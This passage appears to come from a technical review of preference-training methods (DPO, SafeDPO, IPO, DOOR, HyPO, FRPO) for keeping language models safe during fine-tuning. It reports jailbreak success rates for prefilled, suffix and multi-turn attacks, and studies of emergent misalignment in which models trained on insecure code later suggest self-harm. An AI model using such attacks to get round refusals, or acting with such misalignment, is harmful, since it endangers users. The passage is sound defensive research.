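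The researchers collected 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics and disguised them with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Each model answered the training prompts, and its unsafe answers served as the rejected answers in its own set of preference pairs. The chosen answers were safe ones from two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small.

Training on around 2,000 pairs reduced the success rate of attacks by 10% to 30% on topics and attack styles absent from training. Afterwards, the most successful attack style worked about 5% of the time. Training cost about $3 for the smaller models and $20 for the largest. Llama Guard 3, which judged the answers, agreed with human reviewers on 77.7% of answers, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with one another (75.5%). The ranking of a model before and after training is therefore credible, but the judge is not accurate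 enough to support a score as precise as 99.90%.

These two studies support preference training more than they support favoring the aligned model's answers. In the jailbreak study, the aligned model wrote the rejected answers, because the aim was to correct its failures. Token-level matching on the same prompts would have preserved those failures. Preference objectives therefore have an advantage when the original model is unsafe on some prompts, because the chosen answers can come from another source.

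### When the preferred answer is unsafe

Always labelling the aligned reference's answer as the safer one produces some wrong labels, because the reference sometimes complies with a harmful request and the other model sometimes refuses one. Human preference labels can also favour a harmful answer, because people may prefer it for being more detailed.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a safe or unsafe label for every answer. If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If only the other answer is safe, the two swap places. If both are unsafe, the pair is discarded. DPO then runs as usual on the remaining pairs.

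In the derivation above, if every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is zero for those answers and the optimal model never produces them. The safe answer must therefore be preferred in any pair that contains one safe and one unsafe answer. If all safe answers earn the same reward, the optimal model is the reference model with its unsafe answers removed. For a reference model that answers harmfully 1% of the time, this solution is 0.01 nats away in reverse KL, so the ideal form of the method barely changes a model that is already safe.

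SafeDPO also adds a safety margin $\Delta$. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta m-\Delta)$. Without the margin, the weight on the pair starts at 0.5. With $\Delta = 10$, it starts near 1 and falls to 0.5 only when $\beta m$ reaches 10. Kim and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ doesn't change the ideal solution, where the gap between safe and unsafe answers is already infinite, but it does affect how strongly a finite training run separates them. Setting $\Delta$ to 50 made the model less helpful.

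The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The model was tested on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Many of the harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Training pairs | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts (%) | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly (%) |
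|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful answer chosen | 85.5 | 0 |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe | 73.5 | 0.4 |
| DPO, less harmful answer chosen | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| SafeDPO | 0 | 12.4 |

The gap between 73.5% and 0% is good evidence that a model needs examples of what to avoid. The filter discards pairs in which the unsafe answer was more helpful, while SafeDPO reverses the preference in those pairs and trains the model to make the unsafe answers less likely. The margin alone cannot explain the gap, because in a separate test on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, SafeDPO was already highly safe without it (Δ = 0), and adding it to ordinary DPO didn't make that method comparably safe.

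But SafeDPO also refused about 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, three times as many as DPO trained to prefer the less harmful answers. When human raters scored answers to PKU-SafeRLHF questions, safety rose from 0.43 before preference training to 0.943 with SafeDPO, while helpfulness fell from 0.868 to 0.499. Many of those questions are harmful, so some loss of helpfulness is intended. SafeDPO's share of safe answers stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% for models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

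The same rule would work for pairs of answers from an aligned reference model and a damaged copy. A classifier labels both answers, and the developer reverses or drops pairs where the reference did worse. The developer can also leave out pairs in which both answers are safe, since the fact that the damaged copy wrote an answer is, alone, a weak reason to train the model against a safe answer.

### Adding pairs to task training

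To protect a model while it learns a new task, a developer can add the preference loss to the task loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\text{task examples})+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{safety pairs}).$$

Each training step then uses both task examples and preference pairs. The model learns the task through ordinary cross-entropy, and the safety signal comes from complete answers to separate prompts. The extra compute and storage are moderate. For a fixed set of pairs, the developer can compute the reference model's log probabilities in advance and store two numbers per pair, one for each answer, whereas matching the full distribution requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

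The weight in DPO's gradient makes the protection partly self-adjusting. Suppose β = 0.1 and training starts from the aligned reference, so the margin on every pair starts at zero. The weight is then 0.5 in the first step, and the preference loss acts before the model has lost any safety. Once the margin on a pair reaches 30 nats, the weight drops to 0.05 and the task loss dominates. If the task data then weakens the refusal and the margin shrinks back to zero, the weight returns to 0.5.

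Rejected answers are harder to find here than in a repair, because the model starts fine-tuning as the aligned reference, which rarely gives unsafe answers. A developer could fine-tune one copy in the ordinary way and collect its harmful answers, take answers from an uncensored model, or elicit them with jailbreaks. The pairs may also need to include harmless requests, with a helpful answer chosen over a refusal, because training only on harmful requests would not penalize refusals of harmless ones.

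The formula also leaves both log ratios free to fall, because it rewards only the difference between them. If the chosen refusal loses 5 nats and the rejected answer loses 25, the margin is 20 and the loss improves, although the refusal is now about 150 times less probable than in the aligned reference. Researchers call this drop in the refusal's probability likelihood displacement.

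## Does a preference loss keep the model near its reference?

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss contains no KL term. The loss depends only on the margin between the two log ratios, and a model can reach the same margin while staying close to the reference or moving far from it.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen answer is a refusal. Both log ratios start at zero, where the loss is 0.69. Training then lowers the refusal's log ratio to −3 and the rejected answer's to −10. The margin is now 7, so the loss falls to −log σ(0.7), or 0.40, even though the refusal is 20 times less likely than under the reference.

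The missing probability must go to answers outside the pair. The table uses assumed reference probabilities of 0.6 for the refusal and 0.1 for the rejected answer.

| Model | Refusal | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reference | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Log ratios of −3 and −10 | 0.03 | 0.000005 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Log ratios of +0.5 and −6.5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

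The two trained models have the same loss. In the middle row, the 0.97 probability could be on other polite refusals, in which case little is wrong, or on a harmful answer to which the reference gave a probability of 0.001. In the second case, the reverse KL would be about 6.6 nats, and the loss would still be 0.40.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They looked for it in the simplest setting they could find, where each prompt contained a statement and the model said in one word whether it agreed. After a round of supervised training on the chosen words, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of words. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during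 training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Pair | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
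| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The size of the fall in probability is a poor guide to the harm. In Llama, almost all the probability of "Yes" moved to "yes", which means the same thing. The harm came from pairs with similar meanings, where training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". Researchers had earlier attributed the fall to long answers, large datasets or the supervised round beforehand, but this experiment used one-word answers and one prompt, and the fall also occurred in base models that skipped the supervised round.

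The word vectors that turn the model's hidden state into logits explain this. The gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden state is the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, $W_{+} - W_{-}$. Moving the hidden state a small step in that direction changes the logit of any word $z$, with vector $W_z$, in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_{+} - W_{-})$.

Suppose the word vectors have one coordinate, which measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is the chosen word and "Never" the rejected one, training moves the hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1, towards agreement. A step that raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5 lowers "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 1. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both. The example leaves out updates to the word vectors, which the full analysis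 includes. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen word tends to lose more probability when its vector points in a similar direction to the rejected word's.

For longer answers, they derive a similarity score from the hidden states at every position. Let $H^{+}$ be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen answer and $H^{-}$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

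$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^{+}, H^{-} \rangle - \|H^{+}\|^2.$$

A high score predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. The derivation is a rough approximation that assumes training can adjust each hidden state freely and replaces a set of coefficients with 1 because most of them turned out to be positive. To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues split UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into groups of 512 pairs by score and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group. The ranking of the groups by score exactly matched their ranking by how much probability the chosen answers lost. Chosen answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Neither the number of edits between the two answers nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the result.

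The score also suggests a risk in a kind of pair that seemed ideal earlier. The chosen answer is "I cannot assist with that", and the rejected answer adds a harmful script after the same sentence. The hidden states over the shared sentence are identical, so $H^{-} = H^{+} + E$, where $E$ sums the states over the script, and the score reduces to $\langle H^{+}, E \rangle$. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of inner products between hidden states were positive, so this score would almost certainly be positive too. Training on the pair may therefore make the refusal less likely, even though the pair marks exactly where the model should stop.

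### Training that was meant to increase refusals

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement can undo safety training by training Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the pairs.

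Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their rates on the held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training included no helpfulness data that could have weakened the refusals, so the preference loss alone caused the drop.

Both models were already fairly safe, and for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. Most of the training therefore pushed the models to prefer one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" over "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

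Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusal rates and raised them above their starting level. This version of the score used averages instead of sums, because longer rejected answers otherwise score higher. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. DPO also worked on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many models, where the chosen answers gained probability.

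The low-scoring pairs mostly had one refusal and one compliant answer. Fewer than 30% of the pairs can have been of this kind, which may be why the filter stopped working when it let more through. A developer might get much of the benefit without the score by keeping only these pairs. This is a stronger reason than the one given earlier for dropping pairs in which the aligned reference and the damaged copy both refuse.

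Training on pairs of similar answers is not always harmful. Chen and colleagues restored a quantized model's refusals with pairs that mostly contained two safe answers, but their prompts were harmless, so few pairs compared one refusal with another. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement occurs in every setting.

### When every preference is certain

Apart from displacement, a preference loss can fail to limit how far the model moves from its reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β loses its influence when one answer always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite gap in reward, so the ideal DPO model gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

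Real preferences are rarely so certain, but they can look certain in a small dataset. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks certain. In safety pairs, the preference is certain by design because the developer always prefers the refusal.

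Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the older procedure with a separate reward model suffers less from this, because developers regularize the reward model and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty therefore still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the margin a finite target:

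$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats, and exceeding it increases the loss. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference, and one always wins. The ideal IPO model gives the winner a probability of 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The ideal DPO model gives it 100% at all three values. In small simulations with three answers, DPO converged on the winner for every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β grew. These are toy problems without a language model. A developer can also keep DPO's margin finite by stopping training early.

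*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the gap between the log ratios without limiting either one. In the opening example, log ratios of −3 and −8 would give an IPO loss of zero, even though the refusal would be 20 times less likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO.

### Answers that the data does not cover

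Measuring reverse KL requires samples from the fine-tuned model, but DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without sampling from the model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that a model trained with DPO can therefore move arbitrarily far from its reference, even when it has learned the preferences in its data almost perfectly.

The proof uses three possible answers. The reference gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, while the ideal model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A model with probabilities of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10 has the same ratio between the first two answers as the ideal model, so its DPO loss is the same. But its reverse KL is infinite, because it sometimes gives an answer that the reference never gives.

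A real language model gives every text some probability, so its KL from the reference is finite, but it can still be very large. DPO's guarantee depends on coverage, meaning a limit on how much more likely any answer can become than under the reference. The guarantee is weak for harmful answers because a safe reference gives each of them a tiny probability, and a dataset can list only a few of them as rejected.

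Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty does better in this theory because it samples from the model during training. If rewards lie between −R and R, the reverse KL of the best model is at most 2R/β. This bound is a weak safety guarantee. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows 20 nats, but 4.61 nats are enough to turn a reference that answers harmfully 1% of the time into a model that always answers harmfully.

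Song and colleagues also argue that a falling probability for the chosen answer can be a good sign. In their example, three answers are equally spaced on a scale from bad to good, with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints its reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third answer the worst.) The data compares only the first two, so the second is the chosen answer. If the model treats reward as linear along the scale, it can extrapolate that the third is better still. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the second answer falls from 33% to 1.1% and the third rises to 98.9%.

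This success and the "No" over "Never" failure have similar geometric explanations. Training keeps moving the model in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one. If the rejected answer complies and the chosen one refuses, firmer refusals lie further in that direction, and perhaps over-refusal too. If both answers refuse and the chosen one is softer, compliance may lie beyond it. Song and colleagues simulated answers with no shared features, so that learning about one gave no information about the others. In that simulation, DPO raised the probability of unseen answers regardless of their quality.

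### Separating refusal from unlearning

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) attribute DPO's trouble with refusals to its gradient. The same weight multiplies the part of the update that raises the refusal's probability and the part that lowers the harmful answer's, and this weight shrinks as the margin between the two answers grows. Once the harmful answer has become much less likely, DPO stops raising the refusal's probability, even if the refusal has become no more likely. The updates can also raise the probability of answers outside the pair, which takes probability from the refusal.

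Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), uses separate terms for the two jobs. For a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y^s$ and a harmful answer $y^h$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x, y^h_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^h \mid x)}\right).$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on a refusal that follows the opening tokens of a harmful answer, as in the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. The second term, negative preference optimization, makes the harmful answer less likely. A third term, on harmless Alpaca examples, preserves general ability and receives 80% of the total weight.

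A variant, W-DOOR, gives each refusal token the weight

$$\beta_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\pi^*$ is a safer model, such as one trained with DPO, and $\tau$ is 5. If the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.01, the token's weight is 2.2. A token that is ten times less likely under the safer model gets 0.63. Here the weights determine how strongly the model learns each token, whereas β in the constrained loss determines how strongly training holds it back.

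Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over the data. Aligned models wrote the safe answers, and deliberately jailbroken copies wrote the harmful ones. The table gives percentages. "Prefilled" means the attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, and "suffix" means the attacker added an optimized string of characters. HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Model and training | Harmful, prefilled | Harmful, suffix | Harmful, multi-turn | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
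|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama, refusal training | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama, DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama, DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama, W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemma, original | 34.6 | 19.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma, refusal training | 1.0 | 15.6 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
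| Gemma, DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma, DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
| Gemma, W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

Refusal training alone accounts for almost all of DOOR's advantage over DPO against prefilled answers. The unlearning term helps more against suffixes. Multi-turn attacks, which approach the harmful request gradually over a conversation, still succeeded about half the time against most of the models. The XSTest figures are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues describe them as refusals of harmless requests, but 40% would be remarkably high for the original models, and the count may include the test's unsafe requests.

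After a harmful opening, DPO made refusal tokens less likely than in the original model, as the gradient analysis predicts. A lack of recovery examples explains part of DPO's weakness, since adding them also made DPO more resistant to prefilled attacks. W-DOOR resisted these attacks best but moved its model furthest from the original in KL on harmful requests, so a small KL did not explain these models' robustness.

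### When the gradient fades

The constrained loss of Qi and colleagues also has a weight that shrinks during training. With that loss, the model soon stops learning a token that begins a harmful answer, as intended, whereas with DPO it stops learning the refusal.

The next table assumes that the refusal's probability has not changed at all, so that the whole margin comes from the harmful answer.

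| Fall in the harmful answer | DPO's weight on the refusal, β = 0.1 | DPO's weight on the refusal, β = 0.5 | DOOR's weight on the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 nats | 0.27 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 20 nats | 0.12 | 0.00005 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.5. The log-probability of a whole answer can easily fall by 10 nats, since that is only half a nat per token over 20 tokens. At that point, DPO would have almost stopped training the refusal. DOOR's weight stays at 1, but its gradient still shrinks as the refusal approaches certainty, which is a sensible point for training to stop.

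DOOR's unlearning term has the same formula as the constrained loss with the sign inside the sigmoid reversed, applied to a whole answer. Its weight fades once the harmful answer has become unlikely, which is helpful because the model should not learn that text. The constrained loss fades on all the training data, including text that the model should learn, which is one reason that Llama-2 learned less mathematics with it.

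This also weakens the self-adjusting protection that DPO seems to offer during task training. Suppose that safety pairs have lowered the log-probability of a harmful answer by 30 nats, and the task data then lowers that of the refusal by 5. The margin is still 25, so at β = 0.1 the weight is only 0.08. The loss therefore does little to restore the refusal, even though it is about 150 times less likely than under the reference.

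Zhao and colleagues, who object that DPO stops too early, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who object that it never stops, are both right about different quantities. The margin can keep growing slowly without limit, but that growth may not make the refusal any more likely. The early loss of signal matters more in a short run, and the unlimited margin matters more in a long run on a small dataset.

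### What the proposed repairs fix

Displacement remains an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

The simplest fix is to add ordinary cross-entropy on the chosen answer to the loss, with weight λ. In the opening example, the DPO loss improves by 0.29 while the refusal's log probability falls by 3 nats. With any λ above 0.1, that change would raise the total loss. DPO-Positive adds a term that keeps the chosen answer's likelihood from decreasing, according to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026). Both fixes protect the particular refusal in the data, but they don't control which other answers gain or lose probability. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the cross-entropy term kept refusal rates from falling but raised them less than filtering did.

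Other variants change how the two answers in a pair interact. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves their combined probability, which fell from 0.7 to 0.03 in the opening example. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push against a rejected answer according to the pair's current probabilities, so the chosen answer keeps its training signal. This addresses the fading gradient more directly than a cap on the margin would.

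Filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement, but in Razin and colleagues' case it also removed most of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding so much. Its method, MixDPO, keeps difficult pairs and trains on them as part of a curriculum. On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term. UltraFeedback concerns general answer quality, so the result doesn't show that pairs of refusals are safe to keep.

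Sampling new preference pairs during training could correct a shift after it starts. Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs from the model itself, but only once, before training, so when the model later began to comply, no pair contained its new answers. Sampling again would include those answers, and a judge would mark them as rejected. Song and colleagues suggest collecting new preferences this way but did not try it.

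Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) trains on the same fixed pairs as DPO but adds an explicit reverse KL penalty, computed on new answers from the current model. These answers need no labels. On a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO reduced the KL from the reference from DPO's 44.9 nats to 27.1, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL fell from 69.0 to 49.0 nats and the share rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

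HyPO is the only one of these repairs that measures distance from the reference on the answers the model actually gives, so it can detect a move towards an answer that no pair contains. It slows training because the model has to write answers as it learns. The remaining distances are large for summaries of at most 53 tokens, so a developer who wants closeness for safety would need a stronger penalty. Song and colleagues did not test refusals, and HyPO draws its prompts from the preference dataset, so the penalty applies directly only to those prompts.

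## Does closeness on the training text protect other prompts?

HyPO's penalty covers only the prompts in its preference dataset, and every other method that keeps a model near its reference has a similar limit. The constrained loss and PACT are applied to the customer's data, SafeGrad is applied to a small set of safety prompts, and a developer could also use general conversations. In each case, the loss keeps the model close to the aligned reference on the chosen prompts but has no term for other prompts.

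Suppose the aligned reference model answers an arithmetic question correctly 99% of the time and complies with a harmful request 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on arithmetic then shifts the model's weights in a way that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of all other answers combined) and 5 to the log-odds of complying with the harmful request.

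| Prompt | Aligned reference | Fine-tuned model | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic question | 99% correct | 99.1% correct | 0.00005 nats |
| Harmful request | 1% harmful | 60% harmful | 2.1 nats |

This change would barely increase a KL penalty computed on arithmetic. The bound given at the start on harmful answers depends on the KL on the harmful requests themselves, which here is about 45,000 times larger than the KL on arithmetic. Adding the harmful request to the data would not help much if it were rare. As one prompt among 1,000, it would raise the average KL to only 0.002 nats.

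In the example, a penalty on arithmetic would have protected both behaviours if the shift had affected the refusal no more strongly than it affected the arithmetic. Whether closeness on the training text carries over to other prompts depends on how the model's weights connect its behaviours, which only experiments can show.

### Harm that spreads beyond its training data

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, is a demanding test. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to everyday questions, including suggestions of self-harm. The training data doesn't contain such questions, so a penalty computed on that data doesn't directly restrain the answers.

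In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared five defences on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train the models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They computed their KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.1, on the same examples as the task loss.

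Another defence penalized changes in the model's internal activations. Preventive steering added an "evil" direction to the activations during training, to reduce how far training moved the weights in that direction. Inoculation prompting used training prompts that described the model as an evil assistant. The last defence mixed harmless conversations into the training data. For its best version, Kaczér and colleagues left out refusals and chose conversations to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

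They tested each model on eight open-ended questions in three formats, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, first on these general questions and then on held-out questions from its training domain.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1; 3.0 | 0.1; 0 | 0.1; 0.2 | 0.1; 1.9 |
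| No defence | 4.0; 51.6 | 25.3; 22.7 | 19.8; 51.7 | 26.3; 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4; 25.7 | 2.2; 8.7 | 1.6; 35.8 | 2.0; 6.6 |
| Activation penalty | 3.6; 53.0 | 26.8; 22.0 | 20.2; 51.3 | 24.4; 17.7 |
| Preventive steering | 0.1; 51.3 | 1.0; 3.9 | 0.2; 29.7 | 1.8; 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9; 53.2 | 16.5; 18.1 | 9.8; 52.5 | 17.9; 14.7 |
| 5% selected conversations | 0.3; 52.8 | 0.8; 21.7 | 1.5; 52.4 | 1.3; 18.2 |

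Closeness on the training text did protect other prompts here, as the KL penalty cut misalignment on the general questions by at least 90% for every dataset, although training never computed the penalty on those questions. The penalty also reduced what the model learned from the training data, so it might have worked simply by slowing all learning. Weaker penalties help separate the protection from the slower learning.

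| KL weight | Code: general; trained domain | Medical: general; trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0; 51.6 | 19.8; 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1; 52.5 | 15.4; 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5; 50.2 | 10.3; 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4; 25.7 | 1.6; 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04; 7.5 | 0; 6.6 |

At a weight of 0.03, the model still learned nearly all of the insecure coding, but its general misalignment fell by 87%. For medical advice, the same weight halved general misalignment without reducing the harmful advice. Slower learning of the training data therefore can't fully explain the drop in general misalignment.

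The result is somewhat surprising given *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026). According to Kaczér and colleagues, that study found that general misalignment requires smaller weight changes than misalignment in one domain only, and that the general solution is also more stable. If two models give the same answers to the training prompts, a KL penalty on those prompts doesn't make the narrower one more likely. The penalty may instead stop training while the general change is still weak.

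Kaczér and colleagues also cite the study for a limitation of KL regularization, which suppressed the spread of misalignment, but misalignment still generalized after very little training without the penalty. A company that controls every fine-tuning run could keep the penalty on throughout, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make later users do so.

The penalty also reduced general misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 40.8% to 5.8% for legal advice, from 35.4% to 2.5% for medical advice and from 40.8% to 2.9% for security advice. With 5% selected conversations, the rates were 4.0%, 7.9% and 5.7%, so the conversations were no longer clearly better than the penalty.

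Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to details of the data, as *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in answer length explained most of the effect. After the researchers equalized the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The consistent improvement across four datasets and two model sizes suggests that the KL penalty helps, but the size of the benefit may depend on similar details.

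### What the penalty costs on the new task

A penalty on the customer's data discourages the model from changing on the same prompts where the customer wants it to change. To measure this effect, Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic problems in which the symbols had new meanings. In one version, "+" meant multiplication and "×" meant addition, so "4 + 2" was 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the three altered versions from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy did not rise. The selected conversations did not interfere with learning.

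This failure is more complete than the loss itself would suggest. Adding λ times a forward KL to cross-entropy is equivalent, up to a constant, to training on a mixture of the target answer and the reference's distribution, in the proportions 1 to λ. At λ = 0.1, a token to which the reference gave almost no probability should still reach

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda} = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 91\%.$$

This calculation assumes that the two terms average over tokens in the same way and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. A difference in scale between the terms, or stopping after a single pass over the data, could explain why the model learned nothing.

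The KL penalty interfered less with learning on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. The difficulty may therefore lie more in contradicting the reference model's confident answers than in learning something new. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a weight of 1.

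Applying the safety signal to other prompts avoids most of this conflict, as it did with the selected conversations. Kaczér and colleagues trained on those conversations with ordinary cross-entropy. Computing KL on them instead would show whether full matching works better when it does not compete with the task.

### How safety falls with distance

Both approaches require whoever fine-tunes the model to cooperate. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to prepare the aligned model for ordinary fine-tuning before anyone else receives it.

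They first measured how safety changes with distance from the original model. They gave safety training to Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and to a Mistral model, then fine-tuned each on GSM8K with various learning rates, with and without LoRA. The safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though it fell less in the larger models. Most runs ended with a KL divergence below 0.3 nats per token. Around that distance, the models' helpfulness also dropped sharply.

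These distances are far too large for the earlier bound to give any protection. At 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token answer accumulates 60 nats, while the bound in the earlier example stopped limiting harm at 4.61 nats. The curve still describes what usually happens, but it doesn't show that KL causes the loss of safety, because more aggressive training can increase KL and damage refusals at the same time.

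Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), the method that Sabbaghi and colleagues propose, trains for the worst case within a given distance. For an aligned model $\pi$ and a later fine-tuned model $Q$, it seeks

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho,$$

together with the usual penalty that keeps $\pi$ near its own starting point. The inner problem has an exact solution. The worst $Q$ takes each answer's probability under $\pi$, multiplies it by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The developer then only has to train $\pi$ to maximize

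$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

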